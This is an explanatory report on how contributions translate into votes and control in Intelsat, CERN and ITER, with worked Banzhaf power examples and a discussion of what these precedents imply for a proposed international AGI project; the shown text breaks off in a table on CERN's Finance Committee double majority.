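# Investment-weighted control in international technical projects: Intelsat, CERN, ITER and a joint AI project

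## What members of a joint project pay, and what their payment lets them decide

Under investment-weighted control, the more a state contributes to a joint project, the more votes it has. Companies usually allocate shareholder votes this way. States often prefer one vote each, so the members of a joint technical project have to agree on how much control a larger contribution brings. The members of Intelsat, CERN and ITER reached three different agreements, and people who want governments to develop artificial intelligence together now disagree about which one to copy.

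### The three bodies

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, which were replaced by permanent ones in 1973. Its first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every continent. Each state invested through a Signatory, either the government itself or a telecommunications company acting for it. Signatories contributed capital and paid for the service they used. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

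CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954. The treaty limits CERN to fundamental research and rules out military work. Every member state pays towards construction and running costs. CERN's governing body, the Council, sets each state's share every three years based on national income.

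ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. ITER's *Governance* lists seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the founding agreement in 2006. The European Union hosts the reactor and bears the largest part of the cost. All seven contribute mainly by making parts of the machine and delivering them to the site.

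### Why planners of an AI project study them

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very capable AI, has argued for Intelsat as a precedent for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI it means AI that can match the ablest people in practically every kind of economically valuable mental work. Earlier writers had often used CERN as the model, or the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Forethought objects that AGI will probably serve commerce more than science or war, and that Intelsat shows governments jointly owning a technology they expected to profit from. It does not claim that Intelsat is the better model overall, and it leaves open whether an international AGI project is desirable.

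The philosopher William MacAskill took the idea further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as closer to work in progress than the organisation's usual publications. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* summarises his plan. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries he considers essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would invest and receive equity returns. They would also give up some freedom of action by agreeing to restrict the training of the most advanced models outside the project, a contribution that would not appear in any budget.

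CERN appeals to people who want a joint AI project to be more like a public laboratory, with one expensive facility, open results and no member that outvotes the rest. ITER is of interest because the United States, China and Russia sit together on its council, and because its members supply hardware. Members of an AI project might similarly supply compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models.

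On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit AI research laboratory. Its private partners, which include the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years, according to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. (A GPU hour is an hour's work by one GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run.) The laboratory is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

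### Four things a contribution can buy

A paying member's "control" can mean at least four things: votes, contracts, access to the results and physical possession of the asset. A member can have a lot of one and none of another.

In Intelsat, members that invested more had more votes. At CERN, each member state has one vote however much it pays, though it can lose that vote if it falls more than about two years behind on its dues.

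Projects also give work to their members' industries through contracts. Under Intelsat's rules, according to Forethought, members received contracts in proportion to their investment, but only where their firms' price and quality were competitive. ITER members get the work more directly, since each one hires suppliers, often at home, to make the parts it owes the project. A government that has to defend the expense to its own parliament may well care more about this work than about its weight in the council.

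Access to the results differs most between Intelsat and CERN. Intelsat's members had free access to all inventions, technical data and information. CERN has to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so a state that pays nothing can read them too. CERN's members can accept this because a physics paper loses none of its value to them when others read it. Members of an AI project that sold its services would find it harder to accept, because a non-member with a copy of the trained model would have a large part of what the members had paid for.

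Possession depends on where the asset is and who can reach it. Intelsat's members owned the satellites in common and had the right to own and operate the earth stations that communicated with them. Accelerators, reactors and data centres, unlike satellites, have to be on some country's territory. However the members vote, the building relies on the host's power grid and is within reach of its police. A member that hosts the whole data centre but has only a tenth of the votes may therefore be in a stronger position than its share of the votes suggests. The same applies to a lesser degree at the European laboratory, where a state that lends GPU hours keeps the computers and could in principle stop lending.

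Intelsat's investors also earned a return on their capital, so a large investment share (Intelsat's term for a member's percentage of the capital) was worth having even apart from the votes attached to it. CERN and ITER pay no such return.

### Cash and contributions in kind

A member's contribution share is the percentage of the project's cost that it bears. When every member pays in cash, the share is the member's payment divided by the total paid. Some members dislike cash contributions because they leave the project's managers free to buy from whoever offers the best terms.

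A contribution in kind consists of components, staff or services that a member supplies instead of cash, and the project credits them at an agreed value. The member spends the money at home, and its engineers learn how to make the part. If the part costs more than planned and its credited value stays fixed, the member pays the difference. The project must fit together parts it did not buy, from suppliers it cannot easily replace.

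Somebody also has to set the agreed value, and if votes followed contributions, that value could decide whether the states or the private partners held the majority. The European laboratory's 100 million GPU hours a year come to 500 million over five years. Suppose, for illustration, that the members credit them at €1 an hour. The states then contribute €500 million against the private partners' €800 million, and the private share is about 62 per cent of the total. At €2 an hour, the states' contribution doubles to €1 billion and the private share drops to 44 per cent.

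### Thresholds and blocking minorities

Under weighted voting, members cast unequal numbers of votes, here in proportion to what they contribute or use. How much influence the extra votes give depends on the threshold, which is the share of votes or the number of members a decision needs to pass.

The number of votes a proposal needs depends on which states are counted as well as on the fraction required. CERN's Council adopts the budget by two-thirds of the states represented and voting, but a new programme of research needs two-thirds of all member states, so staying away from a vote on a new programme has the same effect as voting no. With nine of twelve members present and voting, the budget needs six votes and the new programme needs eight.

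A high voting threshold creates blocking minorities, which are members or groups with enough votes to stop a decision, even if they could never pass one themselves. Where a decision takes two-thirds of the votes, anyone holding more than a third has a veto. A large contributor that fears being outvoted can therefore bargain for a higher threshold instead of more votes. Small contributors can also use a high threshold to ensure that the largest contributor can't pass decisions alone.

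Under a double majority, a decision passes only if enough states support it and those states also contribute enough of the money. Neither a few large payers nor a large number of small members can then push a decision through alone.

### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence, because influence also depends heavily on the voting threshold. The Banzhaf index measures influence directly. A winning coalition is any group of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if that member left, divided by the total of all members' counts.

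Suppose that A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and that a decision needs 51. Three coalitions can win:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A appears three times in the last column, and B and C appear once each. That makes five appearances in total, so A has 60 per cent of the voting power and B and C have 20 per cent each. B has forty-nine times as many votes as C but no more power, because A needs only one partner and can choose either of them.

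Changing the threshold can change the members' power even if their votes stay the same. If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C together fall short, so every winning coalition must contain both A and B. C's power drops to zero, and A and B have half each. At 100, all three must agree, so each has a veto and they have equal power.

The index is named after John Banzhaf, who used it in 1965 to attack the voting system of a county board in New York State. The British scientist Lionel Penrose had arrived at the same measure in 1946. The board's six members held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 19 to pass. The two largest members together were one vote short, so even a member with a single vote could sometimes decide the outcome. Banzhaf mistakenly assumed that 16 votes were enough, which would have let any two of the three largest members pass a measure and meant that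 the three smallest never made a difference.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of a double majority. Suppose five members contribute 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of a budget. If a decision needs only 60 per cent of the money, the largest member can pass it with any one partner, and its Banzhaf power is 79 per cent. If the decision also needs the support of at least three members, the largest member still has a veto, since the other four together contribute only 50 per cent, but it needs two partners, and its power falls to 48 per cent. The power of each other member rises from about 5 per cent to 13 per cent.

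These figures depend only on the voting rules. The basic index assumes that all combinations of yes and no votes are equally likely, but real members have allies and old quarrels. If B and C in the first example always voted together, C's apparent equality with B would mean little. The index is better for identifying votes that can never change a result than for predicting which members will get their way.

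### Do unequal payers get unequal control?

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) treat control as one of five features that states choose when they set up an institution, alongside membership, scope, centralisation and flexibility. They conjecture that control is more unequal when the contributors are more unequal, because states that contribute more will demand more control and the others will grant it to keep them in the institution. Their examples are the International Monetary Fund's weighted votes and the privileges of the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

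Under the conjecture, members that contribute more get more control, but the conjecture doesn't specify how much more, so a member that pays 40 per cent need not expect 40 per cent of the votes. A state also counts as a large contributor if its behaviour is vital to the institution's success, whatever it pays in dues. On that reading, the Netherlands could ask for more say in an AI project than its payments alone would justify, because it is home to the company ASML, whose machines are indispensable for making the most advanced chips.

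Koremenos and colleagues also conjecture that each member has less control as the number of members grows, and that members keep more power to block decisions when they are unsure about the future. If so, a small group of states building an unpredictable technology would probably settle on unequal votes and many vetoes.

CERN is the obvious difficulty for the main conjecture, because its richer members pay more but have the same single vote as everyone else. Perhaps they get their extra influence informally, or perhaps they value open science enough not to demand more votes. Members who pay different amounts can therefore have equal votes, at least where the product is knowledge that everyone may read.

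| Body | Basis of shares | Main voting rule | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Each member's use of the satellites | Board votes in proportion to investment share | Cash: capital and charges for use |
| CERN | National income | One vote per state | Cash |
| ITER | Negotiated shares, the host's being the largest | Unanimity on the main questions; otherwise weighted votes if consensus fails | Mostly components |

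Which of these rules would suit an AI project depends on four unresolved questions. The largest payer, presumably the United States, might not join at all, or might not feel bound by a vote it lost. People disagree about why Intelsat ended in privatisation, and in particular about whether weighted control contributed. They also disagree about what causes cost overruns and delay in joint projects, with payment in kind one suggested cause. Nobody has settled whether compute, whose price and usefulness change within months, can be counted as a contribution in the way that money or a magnet can.

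## The case for votes that follow investment and use: Intelsat

The simplest argument for tying votes to investment is that whoever pays for a decision should make it. Intelsat's members also tied investment to use. A telephone company expected to send a tenth of the traffic contributed a tenth of the capital and had a tenth of the votes, so the members with the most to gain from another satellite also bore most of its cost. In a 1967 paper in the collection *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, American officials called this the fairest and most logical basis for shares. It also spared the members an argument about what each could afford.

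Intelsat twice adopted rules that tied votes to investment and use. The interim rules of 1964 relied on a traffic forecast and left the United States in control, while the permanent rules of 1971 used measured traffic and limited the largest user's votes.

### The interim rules of 1964

Delegates from seventeen countries met in Washington on 21–24 July 1964 to discuss the interim terms, according to *International Satellite Communications and the Law*. The conference produced two texts, one between governments and one between Signatories, which Her Majesty's Stationery Office published in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). An annex lists a quota, as an investment share was then called, for each of nineteen prospective Signatories. The quota determined the percentage of the capital a Signatory paid, its share in the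 ownership of the satellites and its number of votes on the governing body, the Interim Communications Satellite Committee. The members expected to spend $200 million at first, so the American share was $122 million and the Vatican's was $100,000.

| Country | Quota (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
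| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten smaller European states together | 5.7 |

Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1 per cent, probably in error, since the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only if it is 61.0. The difference matters because newcomers could take up to 17 per cent between them, which would reduce each founder to 83 per cent of its original quota. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent, whereas a quota of 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9, leaving the United States without a majority.

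The quotas came from a forecast of how much long-distance telephone traffic in 1968 would suit satellites. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had gathered the data at a meeting in Rome in 1963, and traffic experts refined them in Montreal in April 1964. According to the American paper of 1967, the figures were preliminary. They took too little account of non-telephone traffic and of regions that would first get modern communications through satellites. They also included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. Forethought points out that this raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

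An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), managed the system. The company dates from 1 February 1963, according to its anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978). It was privately owned, although the US President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat was also the American Signatory, so it cast 61 per cent of the votes on the committee that supervised its work.

The Committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, most decisions took a majority of the votes cast, and Comsat had that by itself. It could not hold a meeting by itself, because a quorum required members with at least 8.5 points more than the largest member. (One point is one per cent of the total votes.)

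Fourteen matters required more than a majority, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, contracts above $500,000, launches, the terms for newcomers and Comsat's fee as manager. A proposal on any of these needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's own vote. The largest member was the United States, and the others had only 39 points between them, so no such proposal could pass without its support.

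### Who could supply the extra points

No single partner had 12.5 points. Britain could reach that total with either France or West Germany, but France and West Germany together had only 12.2. Australia, Canada and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at the start the Americans needed at least some European votes for every decision on the list.

On four of the fourteen matters (the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches), the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the Committee had not decided within sixty days. Australia, Canada and Japan together had exactly 8.5. The American government had insisted on including those three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. If the Europeans voted together, they could delay a contract or a launch for two months, but they could not stop it unless one of the three joined them. Britain had 8.4 points, a tenth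 of a point too few to meet the requirement alone.

The lower requirement applied only to the first two stages of the system, an initial satellite planned for 1965 and basic global coverage for 1967. The Europeans kept their power to block contracts and launches for anything later.

If the Europeans had voted as one bloc, and Australia, Canada and Japan as another, the 12.5-point requirement would have given the United States and Europe each half of the voting power on the Banzhaf index. Australia, Canada and Japan would have had none, because their votes could never have changed a result. Under the rule that applied after sixty days, the United States would have had 60 per cent of the power and the other two blocs 20 per cent each, although Europe had 30.5 points and the smaller bloc had 8.5.

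Newcomers could upset this balance, because their arrival shrank the existing members' quotas while the required number of points stayed the same. If the newcomers had held the full 17 per cent, they could have supplied the 12.5 points without any founding European member. Australia, Canada and Japan together would have dropped to 7.1 points, too few for even the lower requirement. The Europeans' protection was therefore weaker than it appears from the opening figures, at least if the Americans could win over the newcomers.

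In practice, the Committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting thresholds probably mattered mainly in the bargaining beforehand, when members knew who could block a decision and for how long.

### The bargaining over permanent rules

The Europeans accepted American control on the understanding that it was temporary. Under the interim agreement, the Committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the American government then had to call a conference. The permanent rules had to give all their parties a chance to help decide general policy. The governments hoped to have these rules in force by the start of 1970, but the interim ones would continue until they were replaced. Delay therefore suited the United States, whose negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

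An early American paper, from October 1967, proposed votes in proportion to use, a limit of 50 per cent on any member's votes and a two-thirds majority for all substantive decisions. The United States would have given up its power to pass ordinary decisions alone but kept its power to block, since it would still have had more than a third of the votes.

The Americans also offered an assembly of all members, which the interim rules lacked. Its decisions would have needed the support of a majority of the members and two-thirds of the investment. Comsat would have remained manager unless both the governing body and the assembly agreed to replace it, and the United States could have blocked that in either body.

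In February 1969 the American delegation still took much the same line, according to its position papers in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. Its draft treaty again named Comsat as manager and would have forbidden members to use any other satellites for international public telecommunications. The delegation expected resistance on both points. One of its papers lists conditions to attach to regional satellites if the Europeans insisted on having them. The background documents for its position on the manager include a draft by the American communications regulator titled "Manager - Fall Back Position".

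In a memorandum of 3 February 1969, Comsat was more candid about what the partners wanted. Intelsat was then a joint venture with no legal existence of its own, and its members owned the satellites directly. Some partners wanted to make it a separate legal person. Comsat argued that the change was unnecessary for doing business and might cost the company several million dollars a year in tax. It thought the partners wanted the change for political reasons, so that Intelsat would look more like a public international organisation and depend less on Comsat, and that their proposals for an international manager had the same purpose. Comsat conceded that, if so, legal argument was unlikely to persuade them.

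The first conference met in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969. The document list in *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) shows which delegations put forward alternatives. Canada, West Germany and India jointly submitted papers on the organisation's structure, its management and voting in the governing body. Canada was now working with a European state, whereas in 1964 the Americans had counted on it to balance the Europeans. Britain submitted its own paper on voting. Belgium and France submitted one on an international management body, and Switzerland submitted another on what such a body should do. Australia, Belgium and Chile proposed a structure with four tiers, and the final treaty has four organs.

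A preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to reduce the number of proposals. During the second conference, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia, two of the three countries that the United States had brought in as counterweights, offered a compromise that became the basis for the drafting. The final conference agreed on the text in May 1971, and under its terms the United States lost its majority.

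The Americans had also proposed that the new treaty take effect only when two-thirds of the parties, holding 80 per cent of the quotas, had accepted it. According to a note in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the final requirement was two-thirds of the parties with two-thirds of the quotas. The United States had enough quota to block the treaty under either version. The founding Europeans, whose combined quota could not fall below about 25 per cent through dilution, could have used their quotas to block it only under the American version. The treaty took effect on 12 February 1973, eight and a half years after the interim agreement.

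### Shares that follow actual use

Under the permanent rules in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) and its attached Operating Agreement, each Signatory's investment share equalled its percentage of all Signatories' use of the satellites. Intelsat measured use by a Signatory's average daily charges over the previous six months, counting only the days on which charges fell due. Every Signatory had to hold at least 0.05 per cent, even if it did not use the satellites.

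Intelsat recalculated the shares on the first of March each year, and again when a member joined or left. Members whose shares had risen then bought part of the system from members whose shares had fallen. The price depended on the original cost of Intelsat's assets, less depreciation and debts. If that net value was $300 million, a member whose share rose from 4 to 5 per cent paid $3 million.

A member with growing traffic could ask to keep its old investment share instead of increasing it, if other members were willing to take up the difference. Members' shares of investment could therefore differ from their shares of use, but only by consent.

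When the Board of Governors needed capital, it called on each Signatory in proportion to its share. Signatories recovered their money through the charges for using the satellites, which were the same for every customer buying a given type of service. The revenue first covered running costs, then repaid capital and provided a return on it. The Board had to set the rate of return as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets, with an allowance for risk. A heavy user therefore got its capital back with a fair return, but no member could expect to make large profits at the others' expense.

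Under the permanent rules, contracts were no longer linked to investment. They went to the best bid, and the Board was to break ties in a way that encouraged worldwide competition.

### Votes on the Board

The Board of Governors ran the system. A Signatory had its own governor if its investment share reached a minimum, which the members adjusted every year to keep the number of governors at about twenty. Smaller Signatories could combine their shares to reach the minimum. A group of at least five Signatories from the same world region could also have a governor regardless of their investment, with at most two such governors per region and five in all.

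A governor's votes depended on investment, but only on the part that came from use for international services or for domestic links across the sea, foreign territory or exceptional natural barriers. Members could therefore buy capacity for other domestic use without gaining more control over the system. If a Signatory had an investment share of 6 per cent and a third of it came from ordinary domestic television, it paid 6 per cent of the capital, but its votes were based on only 4 per cent.

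No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The other governors split any excess equally, however much they had invested. If one governor on a board of twenty were entitled to 52 per cent, each of the other nineteen would receive about 0.63 of the 12 surplus percentage points. A governor with 10 per cent would rise to 10.63 per cent, and a governor with 1 per cent would rise to 1.63 per cent. The smallest investors therefore gained the most relative to their existing shares, and they gained more than they would have if the excess had been divided in proportion to investment.

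The Board was supposed to seek unanimity. If it could not agree on a matter of substance, a proposal could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of all the votes supported it; or
- all the governors except three supported it, whatever their votes.

On a board of twenty, the second way required seventeen governors. Suppose that governor A had 40 per cent of the votes:

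| Governors in favour | Their share of the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All except A | 60% | Passes, with 19 governors |
| All except A and two others | Less than 60% | Passes, with 17 governors |
| All except A and three others | Less than 60% | Fails |
| A and three others with 27% between them | 67% | Passes against 16 governors |

A member at the cap therefore could not block a decision unless three other governors also withheld their support. Under a plain two-thirds rule, 40 per cent of the votes would have been a veto, so the clause about three governors reduced the power of the United States at least as much as the cap did. The largest member also could not keep the Board from meeting by staying away, because all the governors but three made a quorum.

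The small investors had limited protection. They could pass a proposal over the largest member's opposition if nearly all the governors agreed, but they could not stop four large investors with two-thirds of the votes, even if all sixteen other governors opposed them.

Each governor had one vote on procedural questions. A large investor might gain by having a question treated as substantive, so the chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive. Two-thirds of the governors present and voting, again with one vote each, could overrule him.

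### Two bodies with equal votes

Intelsat also had two bodies in which every member had one vote, whatever its investment. Governments met in the Assembly of Parties, normally every two years, and Signatories met in the Meeting of Signatories once a year. Both bodies decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Article VIII of the 1971 agreement gives each Signatory one vote in the Meeting, although a table in Forethought's report describes voting there as weighted by use.

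The mistake matters because the Meeting controlled some of the money. Intelsat's net capital and outstanding commitments could not exceed $500 million. The Board could raise that ceiling by a tenth on its own, but anything more needed the Meeting's approval. Dozens of small users could therefore stop a few large ones from building a much bigger system, even if the large ones would have paid for most of it. The Meeting also set general rules for charges, for allotting capacity and for approving earth stations.

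Although the treaty describes the Assembly as the principal organ, the Assembly had less power over the business than the Board. On general policy it could only express views and make recommendations, and it could not interfere with the Board's powers. It did decide on amendments to the treaty, and it had to confirm the Director General, who was to take over the management from Comsat. Comsat stayed on under contract until the end of the sixth year.

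| | Interim rules, 1964 | American proposals, 1967–69 | Permanent rules, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | Its quota, at first 61% | At most 50% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | Largest member plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Could the largest member block alone? | Yes | Yes, with more than a third of the votes | No |
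| Bodies of all members | None | Assembly with a double majority | Assembly and Meeting, one vote each |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat, unless both bodies replaced it | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own Director General |
| Legal form | Joint venture | Joint venture | Separate legal person |

The permanent Intelsat therefore used investment to decide who ran the satellites, and equal votes to decide how large the system could grow and on what general terms members could use it. Anyone citing Intelsat as a precedent for weighted voting has to say which version they mean.

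### The argument for an AI project on these lines

In their 2025 report for Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar mostly mean the early Intelsat. They assume that no international AGI project is feasible unless the United States wants it. Weighted voting would let the US government keep primary control, and requiring supermajorities for important decisions would give its allies a say in them. One vote per state would require the country with the leading AI companies to accept that its partners could outvote it from the first day.

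The United States could have built a satellite system without partners. It had the technology, and Comsat raised $200 million from investors in 1964. But American officials wanted a joint system, mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. They also needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. MacAskill and Hadshar think a joint AGI project could similarly give the United States access to allied talent and resources, more influence over how other countries develop AI, and greater legitimacy. Its allies would get access to the technology and a voice in how it was used.

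Their case also rests on speed, as the interim agreement was signed two years after the American law that created Comsat. The Americans decided early to leave out the United Nations and the developing countries, partly because they expected them to demand equal votes. The Europeans saved more time by negotiating together. Above all, both sides could postpone their disagreements because the agreement was explicitly temporary.

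The postponement was also an exchange, in which the United States accepted less control later in return for having most control while the members chose the basic technology. The telephone company AT&T had been developing satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly the busy routes between rich countries. Intelsat instead adopted the geostationary satellites that the American government preferred, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a joint AGI project could give governments a similar chance to steer the technology towards safer and more useful applications.

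The exchange made sense for the Europeans because they expected the American lead to shrink. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but found that they lacked the technology. They could expect to bargain from a stronger position a few years later. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AI may differ on this point. If American dominance grows, the United States has less reason to promise to give up influence later.

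Intelsat's interim rules lasted eight and a half years, and one of MacAskill and Hadshar's reasons for wanting a quick agreement is that AGI may arrive within five. An AI project with an equally long interim period could therefore make all its most important decisions before it had permanent rules, so allies would have to judge the offer by its interim rules. Intelsat's interim rules, agreed in 1964, let the other members block decisions on fourteen listed matters if enough of them voted together, and left everything else to the American company. If an AI project's list omitted the decision to train a larger model or to release one, the largest member could take that decision alone.

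The allies' access to technology was also limited. MacAskill and Hadshar name this access as one of the main benefits to the Europeans, and Intelsat's members did receive the inventions and data that came out of its contracts. But under the interim text printed by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, members could use them free of royalties only for Intelsat's own satellites and equipment, and the rule did not cover rockets. A French firm, for example, had no royalty-free right to use them in a French national satellite. Similar terms in an AI project would let members help build the joint model but not copy its methods at home, which might make the project more acceptable to the United States and less attractive to other countries.

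### Where satellites and AI differ

MacAskill and Hadshar concede that AGI differs from satellite communications in several ways, including its much larger potential gains. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market, even without AGI, at more than $600 billion. They expect the larger gains to help, because even a small share would be worth having and allies might accept worse terms to get it.

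Intelsat's financial rules might also be unworkable for an AI project. They suited a business whose assets were worth roughly what they had cost and whose investors earned an ordinary return. A trained AI model might be worth many times its cost. If members could buy larger shares each year at cost less depreciation, every member would have an incentive to increase its use just before shares were recalculated, and the existing owners would refuse to sell at that price. An AI project could still base shares on use, but it would need another way to value them.

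Military uses are a more serious obstacle. Intelsat's governments largely kept them out of the agreement. The permanent treaty did not apply to separate satellites that served only national security, and armed forces set up their own systems. Military uses of AI are harder to separate, since the same general-purpose model may help both an engineer and a weapons designer. If each government could exempt whatever it called national security, the exemption might cover the most capable models. MacAskill and Hadshar propose giving full access only to a few trusted founders and more limited access to a wider group of members. They also think AI might eventually help check that nobody was using the models for military purposes, though they regard this as far from certain.

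Governments also know less about AI than they knew about telecommunications when Intelsat began. They had regulated telecommunications and subsidised cables for at least half a century before Intelsat, and the American government had developed much of the early satellite technology. Private companies lead in AI and own nearly all the specialised chips. A government that joined a project would first need the cooperation of firms that may not want the project, unless it could quickly hire people with the same skills.

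The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in 1964. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC supply things that American AI developers cannot currently get elsewhere. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this dependence to make an agreement more valuable to both sides but slower to negotiate, because partners with more bargaining power can hold out for better terms.

Intelsat's formula gave no votes for this kind of contribution, so a country that made an indispensable component but sent few telephone calls had few votes. If the Dutch government wanted votes for ASML's machines, it would have to bargain for an exception, as the Europeans did in 1964 when they got the rule about 12.5 points.

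## The case for one vote per state: CERN

CERN's founders gave every member state one vote in the Council, although richer members pay more. According to CERN's published scale of contributions, Germany owes 251.9 million Swiss francs for 2026 and Estonia owes 2.1 million. With equal votes, CERN does not have to measure how much each country uses the accelerators, as Intelsat did with its satellites, and a change in a member's income never changes its vote.

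Equal votes give small countries a reason to join. Estonia pays 0.17 per cent of the members' contributions, so under weighted voting it could expect almost no influence. At CERN it has the same say as Germany in choosing the Director-General. Large members, however, risk paying for decisions they opposed. Since 1991 the Council has reduced that risk by counting contributions as well as states when a committee reviews its financial decisions.

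### What each state pays

Under the Convention, a member's contribution share depends on its average net national income over the latest three years for which figures exist. Two-thirds of all members must approve the scale of contributions. The same majority can cap the percentage that any one state pays towards a programme, after which any participating state can veto a change to the cap. It can also adjust a state's share for special circumstances, such as a low income per head.

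In November 1992, two years after reunification, Germany asked for a reduction in its contribution under the special-circumstances clause. The Council agreed three weeks later, according to CERN's *Draft Resolution on the Contribution of Germany*. Germany kept its one vote even though it paid less than the formula required.

A state that joins CERN late makes a special contribution towards what the other members have already spent on construction, and CERN uses the money to reduce their payments. Unlike an Intelsat member, the newcomer does not buy a share that it could later sell. Its payments give it a claim on the assets only if the members dissolve CERN, when they divide any surplus in proportion to what each has paid.

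A state loses its vote automatically when its arrears exceed its dues for the current year and the year before. If it owes 10 million francs a year, it can fall up to 20 million behind without losing its vote. Two-thirds of all members can restore the vote if the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. Under CERN's (2023) rules of procedure for its Council, the state must also offer a plan for settling the debt, and it keeps the restored vote only while it follows the plan.

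### How many states a decision needs

CERN now has 25 members. How many of them must agree on a decision depends on how hard it would be to reverse and how much it would change the organisation.

| Majority required | Votes needed | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 25 | Admitting a member; amending the Convention |
| Two-thirds of all members | 17 | New programmes; the scale of contributions; appointing or dismissing the Director-General; expelling a member that breaks its obligations; agreements with outside states |
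| Two-thirds of members voting | 17 if all vote | The budget |
| More than half of members voting | 13 if all vote | Everything else |

On the 2026 scale, the thirteen smallest contributors together pay 12.5 per cent of the money and could pass any decision in the last row. The nine smallest pay 5.8 per cent and could defeat a budget. The six largest pay just over 70 per cent but have only six votes.

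In practice the Council often avoids these majorities. Its rules allow it to require consensus for a decision of major importance, which means that no vote is held and no member objects. It admits associate members this way. Consensus gives every state a veto, so a small member can have more power when the Council seeks political unity than when it counts votes.

The members also have little power over CERN's staff between meetings. The Director-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government, and the Convention bars governments from trying to influence them. By contrast, Intelsat's first manager also held the largest share of its votes.

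### Voting only on the programmes a state joins

The Convention lets members divide CERN's work into programmes and choose which to join. A state pays only for the programmes it has joined, and only participants vote on most questions that concern a single programme. Other members can vote if the question directly affects a programme they have joined.

As an exception, every member votes on decisions that need two-thirds of all members. If such a decision concerns one programme, the majority must also include two-thirds of that programme's participants. For example, if 12 of the 25 members run a programme, changing its definition takes 17 votes, including at least 8 from those 12. Non-participants therefore cannot change a programme without the support of most of the states that pay for it.

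This arrangement gives large payers some of the protection of weighted voting while keeping votes equal. It also lets a group of members pursue a programme that the rest do not want to fund, provided that two-thirds of all members approve it.

But a state cannot use the choice to avoid the main accelerators. Every member must join at least one programme within what the Convention calls the basic programme, and in December 1978 the Council merged all the programmes within it into one, according to CERN's 1994 *Draft Resolution Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*. The draft also placed the new collider in that merged programme. A government that disliked the collider's price could not stay in CERN without paying for it, so it had a strong reason to settle the terms before approval.

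### A second majority, counted in money

The budget goes to the Finance Committee before it reaches the Council. Each member state has one vote on the committee, which can only make recommendations on most large questions. However, many of its recommendations require a double majority under its terms of reference (CERN, 2022).

To recommend a budget, the committee needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. The medium-term plan, which covers several years' spending, needs only a simple majority. In both cases, the states in favour must also provide 70 per cent of the contributions of the states present and 51 per cent of all members' contributions. The committee ignores abstentions when it counts states, but in the 70 per cent test they have the same effect as votes against.

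If all 25 members attend, any group that pays more than 30 per cent can therefore block the recommendation. No state pays that much alone. On the 2026 scale, only three pairs of states do, and Germany belongs to all of them:

| States opposed | Their contributions | Contributions in favour | Financial majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 79.6% | Reached |
| Britain and France | 28.0% | 72.0% | Reached |
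| Germany and Italy | 30.08% | 69.92% | Missed |
| Germany and France | 33.4% | 66.6% | Missed |
| Germany and Britain | 35.5% | 64.5% | Missed |

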